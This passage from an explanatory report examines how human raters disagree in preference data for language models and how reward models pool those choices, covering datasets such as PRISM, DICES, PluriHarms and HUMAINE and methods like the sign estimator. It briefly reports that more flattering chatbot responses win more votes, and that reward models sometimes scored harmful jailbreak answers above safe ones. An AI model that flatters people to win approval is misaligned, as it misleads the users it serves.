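| Model×rater and sentence×model | 8.1% | Yes |
| Residual | 32.6% | Yes |

The 22.9% for sentence×rater means that a rater gave the summaries of some sentences higher scores, whichever model wrote them, than her general strictness and the other raters' scores would predict. Each rater's eight scores for a sentence served as repeats. If the raters scored all eight together, a passing mood could have affected them all and would look like taste. A liking that raises all eight scores equally can't make a rater choose one summary over another, so the 22.9% doesn't measure personal preference between summaries.

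The components that could affect a choice add up to 40.7%, and four-fifths of that is the residual. Without repeat ratings, the residual mixes a rater's liking for a particular summary with error. The design can therefore separate error from a general taste for a model or a sentence, but not from a taste for individual responses, which is the kind that preference data mostly record.

The shares are also very uncertain. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and three averages are too few to estimate well how much raters in general differ. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rater variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to almost 40 times the estimate. The correlations between raters, which are based on more data, were low, at 0.17 to 0.18. The women who rated abstract paintings in Vienna agreed slightly more.

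### Changes in the rater's state

Rating errors cancel out in a large dataset if they are independent across raters and have no consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how working conditions could prevent this. They define a "rater state shift" as a lasting change in things like a rater's mood or attention during the work. They call the shift a "rater state confound" if it affects the rater's choices, and "correlated rater state bias" if it affects many raters in the same way.

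Suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two replies half the time, and raters under strain choose it 70% of the time. If half of all choices come from raters under strain, the soothing reply will win 60% of the time. Collecting more choices under the same conditions will only make the 60% estimate more precise, and a reward model will learn to score soothing replies higher.

The usual checks could miss such a bias. Raters who are all under strain may agree with one another, and a rater who judges the same pair again in the same state may repeat her choice. To detect it, a developer would have to compare judgments of the same responses made under different conditions, such as at the start and end of a long shift. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater has just been reading.

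Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have not measured an effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and less comes from people who compare chatbot responses. In the Vienna study, changes in how much the women as a group liked particular pictures explained at most 0.2% of the variance, but a study of students who looked at paintings twice is weak evidence about contractors who read distressing material for months.

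### Predicting a person's own ratings

If people's ratings change from one occasion to the next, an AI model might predict a person's rating better than that person can repeat it. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested this with 30 people in their twenties. Each rated the beauty of 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps and answered a chatbot's questions about their taste. The researchers used 255 of the photographs to build a system for each person, which then predicted that person's ratings of the other 45. More than two weeks later, the participants rated those 45 again.

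The system's predictions were off by 0.55 points on average, less than the average difference between people's first and second ratings. A simpler image model that didn't use the interviews was off by 0.56 on average, also less than that difference. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the same person can later.

A system may predict a person's first rating better than her second rating does simply because both ratings contain random error. Suppose that each rating is a stable liking plus a random error. The difference between two ratings then contains two errors, but a prediction that matched the stable liking exactly would miss the first rating by only one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average miss would be 1/√2, or 71%, of the average difference between the two ratings. For someone whose ratings differ by 0.60 on average,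 a system that knew her taste perfectly would miss by 0.42 on average. A system could therefore know her taste quite imperfectly and still have an average miss below 0.60.

The second session may also have made people look less consistent than they are. Each participant first predicted how five others had rated the same 45 photographs, then rated them again themselves. Thinking about other people's taste could have changed how they saw the photographs.

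The human predictors were the least accurate of all those tested, even though they had seen each person's other 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. The AI system did better than the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 people. The human predictors' errors tended to lean towards their own ratings. Raters who judge responses on behalf of a user, as the InstructGPT contractors did, may likewise let their own taste influence their guesses.

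## Surveys and live votes: what group membership explains

Developers rarely ask raters to judge the same response twice, but they can easily ask how old raters are, where they live and how they vote. If those facts predicted taste, developers could use a short form to infer what a new user wants. Several teams have linked judgments of AI output to information about the raters. Their results suggest that these facts predict little about any one person's taste, although groups can still differ on average.

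Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, describe PRISM and PluriHarms, the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent scores. At Google, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked raters whether a chatbot had said anything unsafe to people who were trying to provoke it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, present Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which raters picked the best of four responses. (Li and colleagues also mention DIVE, a related dataset for AI-generated images.)

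| Dataset | Raters | Material | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 scored responses from 21 models | One rater per conversation |
| DICES-350 | 123 in the US | 350 conversations | Every rater judged every conversation |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India | 990 conversations | 60 to 70 raters per conversation |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 raters on each of 2,582 prompts |
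| PluriHarms | 100 in the US | 150 requests | Every rater judged every request |

DICES-350 and PluriHarms have crossed designs, meaning that every rater judged every item. In PRISM, each person judged only their own conversations, so a low score could reflect either a poor response or a demanding rater.

### Traits and judgments of harm

PluriHarms gives the clearest figures for how much a rater's background explains their ratings. Raters scored the harmfulness of each request from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also collected ten demographic facts about each rater, such as age, income and politics, and 21 psychological measures, such as empathy and moral values, which they condensed into three factors.

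| Predictors | Share of variance in harm scores |
|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their combinations | 6.9% |

People who used social media more or had more experience of online abuse gave higher scores. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower scores.

A rater's traits are the same for all 150 requests, so on their own they can explain only why some people give higher scores overall than others. These overall differences made up about a fifth of the variance in Hehman and colleagues' ratings of faces. If the share is similar here, the traits explain roughly a tenth of the overall differences between raters.

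Strictness doesn't affect a choice between two responses, but traits could still affect choices by changing which requests people find worse. Li and colleagues tested this too and found statistically significant but small effects. For example, ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics each slightly changed how much weight raters gave to harm to children.

Chance could have produced most of the 6.9%, because the larger model has 24 predictors for only 100 people. Even 24 random numbers per person would explain about 24% of the differences in strictness, which is nearly 5% of the total variance if strictness accounts for a fifth of it. The rise from 2.3% to 6.9% is therefore weak evidence that combinations of traits matter. The combinations in the larger model included political differences that were larger among people who had experienced online abuse, and education strengthening the effect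 of a caring, open-minded outlook.

The significance tests have a related problem. The models include a term for each request but none for each rater, so they treat one person's 150 scores as 150 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of, say, her education.

A person's own scores were a better guide. When Li and colleagues showed 100 of a rater's scores to the language model GPT-4.1, its predictions of her other scores were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it saw the average rater's scores instead. Some of that improvement will come from learning how strict she is.

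Aroyo and colleagues planned DICES-350 to have equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, each combining one of three age groups with one of four ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for poor work, and 13 of the remaining 104 were multiracial and fell outside the 12 groups, which left an average of fewer than eight people in each. That is too few to show reliably how, for example, older Black raters differ from older raters in general and from Black raters in general.

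Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others, and that some groups agreed among themselves more than others did. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and white raters by two others.

In DICES-350, the company's safety experts and the majority of raters also disagreed about 34% of the conversations, a divide that isn't demographic. In 30% of all conversations, the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer who replaced the expert labels with majority votes would therefore get a more permissive standard, whatever the demographic mix of the raters.

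### Topics, regions and individuals in PRISM

Groups can differ because they ask chatbots about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the choice of topic. About 11% of the effects were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

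They illustrate the problem with an invented case in which men ask more questions about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores than women would, even if both had the same taste in answers.

To limit this problem, the researchers compared models using only participants who had held equal numbers of ordinary, values-related and controversial conversations. Rankings still varied by region. Meta's Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. However, results also varied so much between random samples of 100 participants that the top ten models were roughly level. Some of the regional shifts are therefore probably due to chance, especially in regions with few participants.

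People's preferences differed even when they asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven nonreligious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?" In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance.

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for the experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each talked to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. One version received a description of the participant, which for some people contained only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, and for others also included a summary of their preferences.

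Participants gave the version with only demographic facts an average of 52 out of 100. The version with a summary of their preferences averaged 59, which is about the same as the version with no personal information. So demographic facts seem to have made the responses worse. But the versions with descriptions also wrote shorter answers, and this accounts for much of their disadvantage. (A version tuned on each person's own earlier choices barely beat one tuned on everybody's.)

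The researchers also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes for how AI should behave. After reading the participant's conversations, it picked their favorite of four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that improvement could come from recognizing good answers, which doesn't require knowing anything about the person.

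Yet when Kirk and colleagues combined the rankings from all the simulated participants, the estimated strengths of the four models correlated at 0.99 with those from the real participants. A method can therefore reproduce a group's average preferences almost perfectly and still predict individual members' preferences poorly.

### Values within five countries

Alongside the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses. For most prompts, two responses leaned towards opposing values (traditional and secular, or security and self-expression) and a third balanced the two. The fourth was Llama's ordinary answer.

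The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each of the two dimensions. In every country, the scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations, such as traditional and security-minded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tastes vary widely within each country. By contrast, 21 language models answering in English nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their scores matched those of only 41% of people.

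People's scores would vary somewhat even if they all had the same taste. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, or fewer if she sometimes picked Llama's answer, because the main analysis excludes those choices. People who picked at random among the other three responses would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 around the middle, and would be spread equally across all four combinations. The real spread may well be larger, but only the amount beyond what chance would produce is evidence that people's values differ.

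The survey also shows why the choice of responses matters. When a model wrote four responses separately, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a security-minded one. When the researchers asked for four responses that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They used this method to generate the responses in Community Alignment.

Religious and nonreligious raters can't show that they want different things if all four responses to a grieving user are secular. Some demographic effects in other datasets may therefore be weak because the responses were so similar. In the lab studies of faces, the split between shared and personal taste also depended on how varied the faces were.

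### HUMAINE's 66% ceiling

Prolific runs HUMAINE, the largest recent study of this kind. The company sells researchers access to participants, including those in PRISM and PluriHarms, so it stands to gain if AI developers decide they need more human raters or more detailed profiles of them.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. A participant chooses a subject and sends the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, she says which model was better overall and on four qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness, or declares a tie. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, the project had collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models from 23,707 people in the UK and the US by June 2026.

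The researchers tried to predict each vote from the conversation, using measures such as length, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Their predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both responses changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point, even when it also had the rater's past explanations. Other statistical methods did no better.

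Prolific also states that people mostly agree about which response is better when they pick a winner. The votes can't show this, because each conversation had only one judge. If a prediction that ignores who is voting is right 66% of the time, two people judging the same conversations would agree at least 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time. Agreement would be that low if every conversation were equally hard to predict, but it could be as high as 100% if everyone wanted the same things and the predictor failed to recognize them in a third of cases. A ceiling on prediction accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how much taste people share.

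The researchers see support for the ceiling in a different analysis, in which a single factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' five answers (the overall vote and the four qualities). They think the match with 66% is probably no coincidence. But the 65% measures how closely a person's five answers go together, while the 66% is how often a prediction of one of them is right. If each participant answered all five questions the same way, the factor would explain 100% of the variance, but the winner would be no easier to predict from the conversation.

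The wrong predictions could reflect stable taste, passing whims or qualities of the responses that the predictors missed. As of June 2026, Prolific had not run the test–retest study needed to tell taste from whims. In PRISM-X, people's choices were somewhat inconsistent even within one sitting. Participants both scored and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and they ranked their highest-scoring model first only 68.8% of the time.

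### What the "about 1%" measures

Prolific states in its summary that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, but the figure comes from an analysis of how much raters wrote in optional comments, which the researchers treat as a sign of engagement. It doesn't show whether, for example, older people prefer different responses.

Some of the other evidence is more relevant. The researchers sorted votes into patterns according to how the four qualities lined up with the overall winner:

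- In about 42% of votes, one model won on every quality, with at most one tie.
- In about 41%, the winner was better on some qualities and tied on the others.
- In about 17%, the winner lost on at least one quality.

Demographic groups differed by only about one percentage point in how often they produced each pattern. But two people who each prefer one model on every quality produce the same pattern even if they prefer different models. In the closest test of actual preferences, adding information about the rater didn't improve predictions of which model would win. Prolific doesn't report separate results for age, country, education or ethnicity.

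Prolific considers a person's style of judging more important than group membership. Raters were 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat a pattern of votes across the five questions, and a model's share of wins could differ by 25 to 40 percentage points between patterns. However, Prolific notes that the patterns are computed from the votes, so they can only describe a judgment afterwards, not predict it. Someone who always clicks the same column for all five questions would also appear to have a stable style.

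Raters' past votes did help predict whether they would declare a tie. But a rater's tendency to declare ties, like their strictness, doesn't determine which response they prefer.

HUMAINE also provides little evidence about cultural differences. Britain and the United States share a language and much of their media, so a small difference between them doesn't mean that Nigeria and Japan would differ as little. And because participants chose their own topics, a difference between groups may come from what they asked, as in PRISM.

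### How a small effect moves a ranking

Despite these weak demographic effects, models' rankings differ between groups. Several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen rank three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK. Prolific explains that slight tendencies in each person's votes add up over thousands of people, just as a small difference between two countries could lead most people in one to prefer formal responses and most in the other to prefer casual ones.

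The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the 51 models' win rates follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the votes come from each country. The table shows what happens to a mid-ranked model when it is the only one whose win rate differs between the two countries.

| Win rate in the two countries | Variance in the model's results explained by country | Difference in rank |
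|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.04% | About 4 places |
| 52% and 48% | 0.16% | About 8 places |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | About 20 places |

In the first row, someone who knew a voter's country could correctly guess whether the model had won in 51% of votes, instead of 50%. That is practically useless for predicting an individual vote. But the middle of the table has about two models per percentage point, so a two-point gap is enough to move a model past four others. If demographics explained 1% of the variation in which response people prefer, the differences between groups would be very large.

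Small shifts can also be due to chance. With 50,769 votes and two models per vote, an average model has about 2,000 results, or 1,000 per country. The standard error of the gap between its win rates in the two countries is about 2.2 points, slightly more than the gap in the first row. Prolific gives no margin of error for the shifts of three to four places. Several related models moved in the same direction, which is more convincing because chance is less likely to produce that pattern.

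Age may matter more than country. In the earlier analysis of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

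These results don't show how group memberships combine. Petrova and colleagues estimated separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics and added them together, so their model can't detect whether, say, older Hispanic Democrats want something that the sum of those effects wouldn't predict.

### Which features drive choices

Raters in different datasets also reward different features of a response. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to identify these features without choosing them in advance. For each pair of responses, they represented each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model put the features into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally,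 they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
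| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Some features make a response more likely to win in one dataset and less likely in another. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in Anthropic's data. Arena's visitors liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

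The datasets also have different prompts, responses and instructions, so this can't be read as a simple difference between groups of people. PRISM encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is less welcome. Community Alignment's raters don't seem hostile to the environment, since about 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. But the responses they rated often brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as in advice on building a website.

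The effect of length also differed between studies. In PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. In HUMAINE, longer responses were slightly less likely to win. First responses in PRISM-X averaged only about 300 characters, so a little more length may have added useful content.

In Prolific's analysis, more flattering responses won more often, with an odds ratio of 1.33, which fell to 1.12 after adjusting for each model's overall strength. The drop suggests that stronger models flattered more. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to flatter, but weak models usually lose, so if they were the ones flattering, the first ratio would be smaller than the second.

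Community Alignment identifies its raters, so Movva and colleagues could also measure how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Most raters preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. If the effects of other features also follow a bell curve across raters, their averages and standard deviations imply the following:

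| Feature | Average effect | Standard deviation between raters | Raters who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| A requested draft in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Concrete suggestions without a wider critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

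Raters therefore sometimes have opposite tastes in AI responses, as in Higashi's art ratings, and the largest such reversal concerns layout. For most of these features, though, raters differed mainly in how strongly they felt.

Some of these preferences varied with demographic group. The effect of paragraphs differed by age, education and gender, that of spiritual reflections by political leaning, and that of cautious, traditional advice by country. The published results are p-values, which measure how unlikely a difference would be if it were due to chance, and with tens of thousands of choices even a tiny difference can have a very low p-value. The tests also treat all of a rater's choices as independent, so a few prolific raters could make their group look distinctive. The comparison between countries is also narrower than it appears, because the researchers removed all non-English prompts,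 and about two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in other languages.

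## What a reward model learns from pooled choices

A reward model gives each response a single score, so when raters differ, that score has to combine their preferences. For one pair of responses, the result follows from the Bradley–Terry formula.

### One pair of responses

Suppose a share p of all choices go to response A and the rest go to B. Let d be the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B), and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the formula's probability that a rater chooses A. Training looks for the d that makes this average log probability as large as possible:

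p × log σ(d) + (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression is p − σ(d), so the best fit has σ(d) = p, which means

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The learned reward gap between A and B is the log-odds of A's share of the choices. If 51% of raters firmly prefer A and 49% firmly prefer B, the gap is log(0.51 / 0.49), or 0.04. Raters who hardly care and each pick A 51% of the time produce the same gap.

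*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. With a large enough panel, this makes a 51/49 split look unanimous.

The share of choices also hides how strong people's preferences are. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units, so they choose it 88.1% of the time. The other 40% prefer B by 4 units, so they choose A only 1.8% of the time. On average, raters prefer B:

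0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

But A gets 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8%, or 53.6% of the choices, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.14 in favor of A. Raters in the minority already choose B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would add very few choices for B. If they preferred B by 10 units instead of 4, the average preference for B would grow from 0.4 to 2.8, but the learned gap in favor of A would fall only from 0.14 to 0.11.

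The units in this example measure how consistently people choose, which isn't quite the same as how much they care. Someone might pick the shorter response every time without caring much about length. Averaging also assumes that one unit matters equally to everyone.

Disagreement shrinks the learned gap even when it doesn't reverse it. Suppose raters' preferences for A over B follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so that about 69% of them prefer A. A common approximation for the pooled gap is

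mean / √(1 + 0.35 × variance) = 1 / √(1 + 0.35 × 4) ≈ 0.65

The exact figure is 0.61, so the choices look the same as those of a population in which everyone prefers A, but less strongly.

If each woman in the Vienna study chose whichever picture she would have rated higher, differences in personal taste would shrink the pooled gaps between faces to about 64% of what they would otherwise be, and the gaps between paintings to about 57%.

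### Hidden context and the Borda count

With three or more responses, there may be no set of scores that fits all the choice shares at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward model does in that case. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, passing mood or instructions.

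Anthropic's preference data contain hidden context of the last kind, because some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained standard reward models on these data and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness choices and 25% for the model trained on both.

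A reward model trained on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any response any score. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss with respect to every score is zero, which means that each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

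Ranking responses by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average utility (how much people value a response on average) if individual raters' departures from that average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong otherwise with an invented chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns from pooled choices to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the few who need the money.

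The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer happened to collect. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups of users:

| Utility | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose A and B appear in the data equally often. B gets the highest score, in line with its average, if C makes up 2% of the responses, but A does if C makes up 4%, even though nobody's taste has changed. Collecting more choices wouldn't help, since the result already assumes unlimited data. For a similar reason, adding several rewordings of one answer can change the scores of the other answers. Language models often produce such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to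 responses with many close neighbors.

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups compare summaries of different lengths:

| Utility | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it gets the highest score because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Two groups rank it second, and only a group with a mild preference ranks it first. Pooling tends to favor responses like this, which most people find acceptable, over responses that some people love and others dislike.

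Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible answers as the options and estimated each answer's utility for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was every group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility.

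### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be for the average user. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. If the distortion is 2, users may get only half the average utility they could have had. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. As before, β multiplies the gaps in utility, but here it is the same for everyone.

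Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one choice. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response then has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other. The majority's preference is weak, so they pick the special response 38% of the time, while the minority pick it 99% of the time. Overall, it wins almost half of its comparisons, and a tiny change in the size of the groups would make it exactly half. Every pair of responses would then split evenly, so no method could find the special response from the pooled choices, however many users took part.

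| β | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Both figures get worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices contain less information about the strength of a preference. The upper limit for RLHF applies only when the developer doesn't penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. With the usual penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the proof, nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the language model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two responses that the language model does write.

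An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It trains the language model so that, on average, its responses win at least half of their comparisons with those of any rival model that stays within the same limit on drifting. All these figures are worst cases for invented populations, so we can't infer from them how much average utility is lost by training on real pooled data.

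### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that it raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda counts. They also prove that no method can learn from anonymous choices how responses rank by average utility if there are at least two types of user and the chance of a choice varies smoothly with the strength of the preference.

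They propose a partial correction that takes into account how much users' preferences vary:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(mean) + ½ × σ″(mean) × variance

Here σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. In the 60/40 example, the mean preference is −0.4 and the variance is 8.64. The standard formula uses that mean to predict that A will win 40% of the choices, but A wins 53.6%. The corrected formula predicts 61%, an error about half as large. To estimate the variance, the developer needs pairs of choices by the same person, but not the person's name.

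If every type of user judges every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly, but only by discarding most of the data. Suppose a panel has three people who prefer A by 2 and two who prefer B by 4, the same proportions as in the 60/40 example. The log-odds that all five choose A rather than all choosing B are 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2. Dividing by five gives −0.4, the correct average. But a panel like this is unanimous only about once in 540 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use the comparisons that aren't unanimous and still guarantee the right answer. Developers can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type of user, which costs more.

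### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, avoid the need for extra data by assuming that preferences are symmetric, so that for every rater who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The bell curve with a mean of 1 was symmetric in this way. Under this assumption, disagreement shrinks the gap between two responses, but raters still choose the one with the higher average utility most of the time.

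The usual training method wastes this information because it fits the size of every gap, and disagreement shrinks some gaps more than others. Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this method averages raters' preferences with unequal weights. A rater's weight depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the first response, so raters with the firmest preferences count least. A rater who picks at random gets a weight of 0.25 on that pair, compared with about 0.11 for one who picks the same response 88% of the time and about 0.02 for one who picks it 98% of the time. The sign estimator instead finds scores that rank the chosen response higher in as many choices as possible, whatever the size of the gap.

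To test the sign estimator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 people, based on survey answers from real Americans, and judge 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The usual method disagreed with the simulated population's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. A later version of *The Sign Estimator*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds tests on real human feedback, where the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately than the usual method.

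However, the sign estimator does not help when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by at least 3 units. The usual method favors the first option, however strong the minority's preference is. The sign estimator would too, because that option wins between 51% and 53% of the choices. Developers can't tell from the pooled choices whether preferences over a pair of responses are symmetric, since a symmetric population could have produced the same split.

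### Data that would reveal the average

Repeated choices would provide the missing information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person must judge the same pair. If a developer wants to detect a difference in average utility that is half as large, a simple method requires roughly four times as many repeats, while better methods require only a fixed number more.

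If a person chooses A in W out of d repeats, one of their better methods estimates that person's preference as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. In the 60/40 example, the average of these estimates still wrongly favors A with 11 repeats per person, and correctly favors B from 12 on. Another method varies the number of repeats at random, so that most people make only a few. All of these methods assume that each repeat is independent of the others, but people would probably remember their earlier choices. Existing data are also far from providing such repeats. An early dataset from Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average.

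*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. The paper proves that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice, provided that all raters have the same threshold. Its real-world test used choices between rewards received at different dates. Comparing two AI responses also requires a lot of reading, which would make response times harder to interpret.

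A developer could also ask people how strong their preferences are. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses answers such as "strong" or "weak", which are easier to give than a number and already appear in many preference datasets. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking how much people would pay for the better response. If one language model is better at medical questions and another at birthday poems, choices show only which model wins each comparison. Payments can also show that the medical questions matter more. However, richer people can afford to pay more, so their preferences would look stronger.

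Knowing which groups users belong to also helps. The method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives different responses to users in different groups. It guarantees every group the lowest distortion in Gölz and colleagues' table, even when the groups overlap, and comes close to a perfect distortion of 1 for a group whose members share a favorite. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Groups based on age or education would probably help less with AI responses, since those traits predict little about individual taste. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots also have access to users' settings and instructions.

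### The four components after pooling

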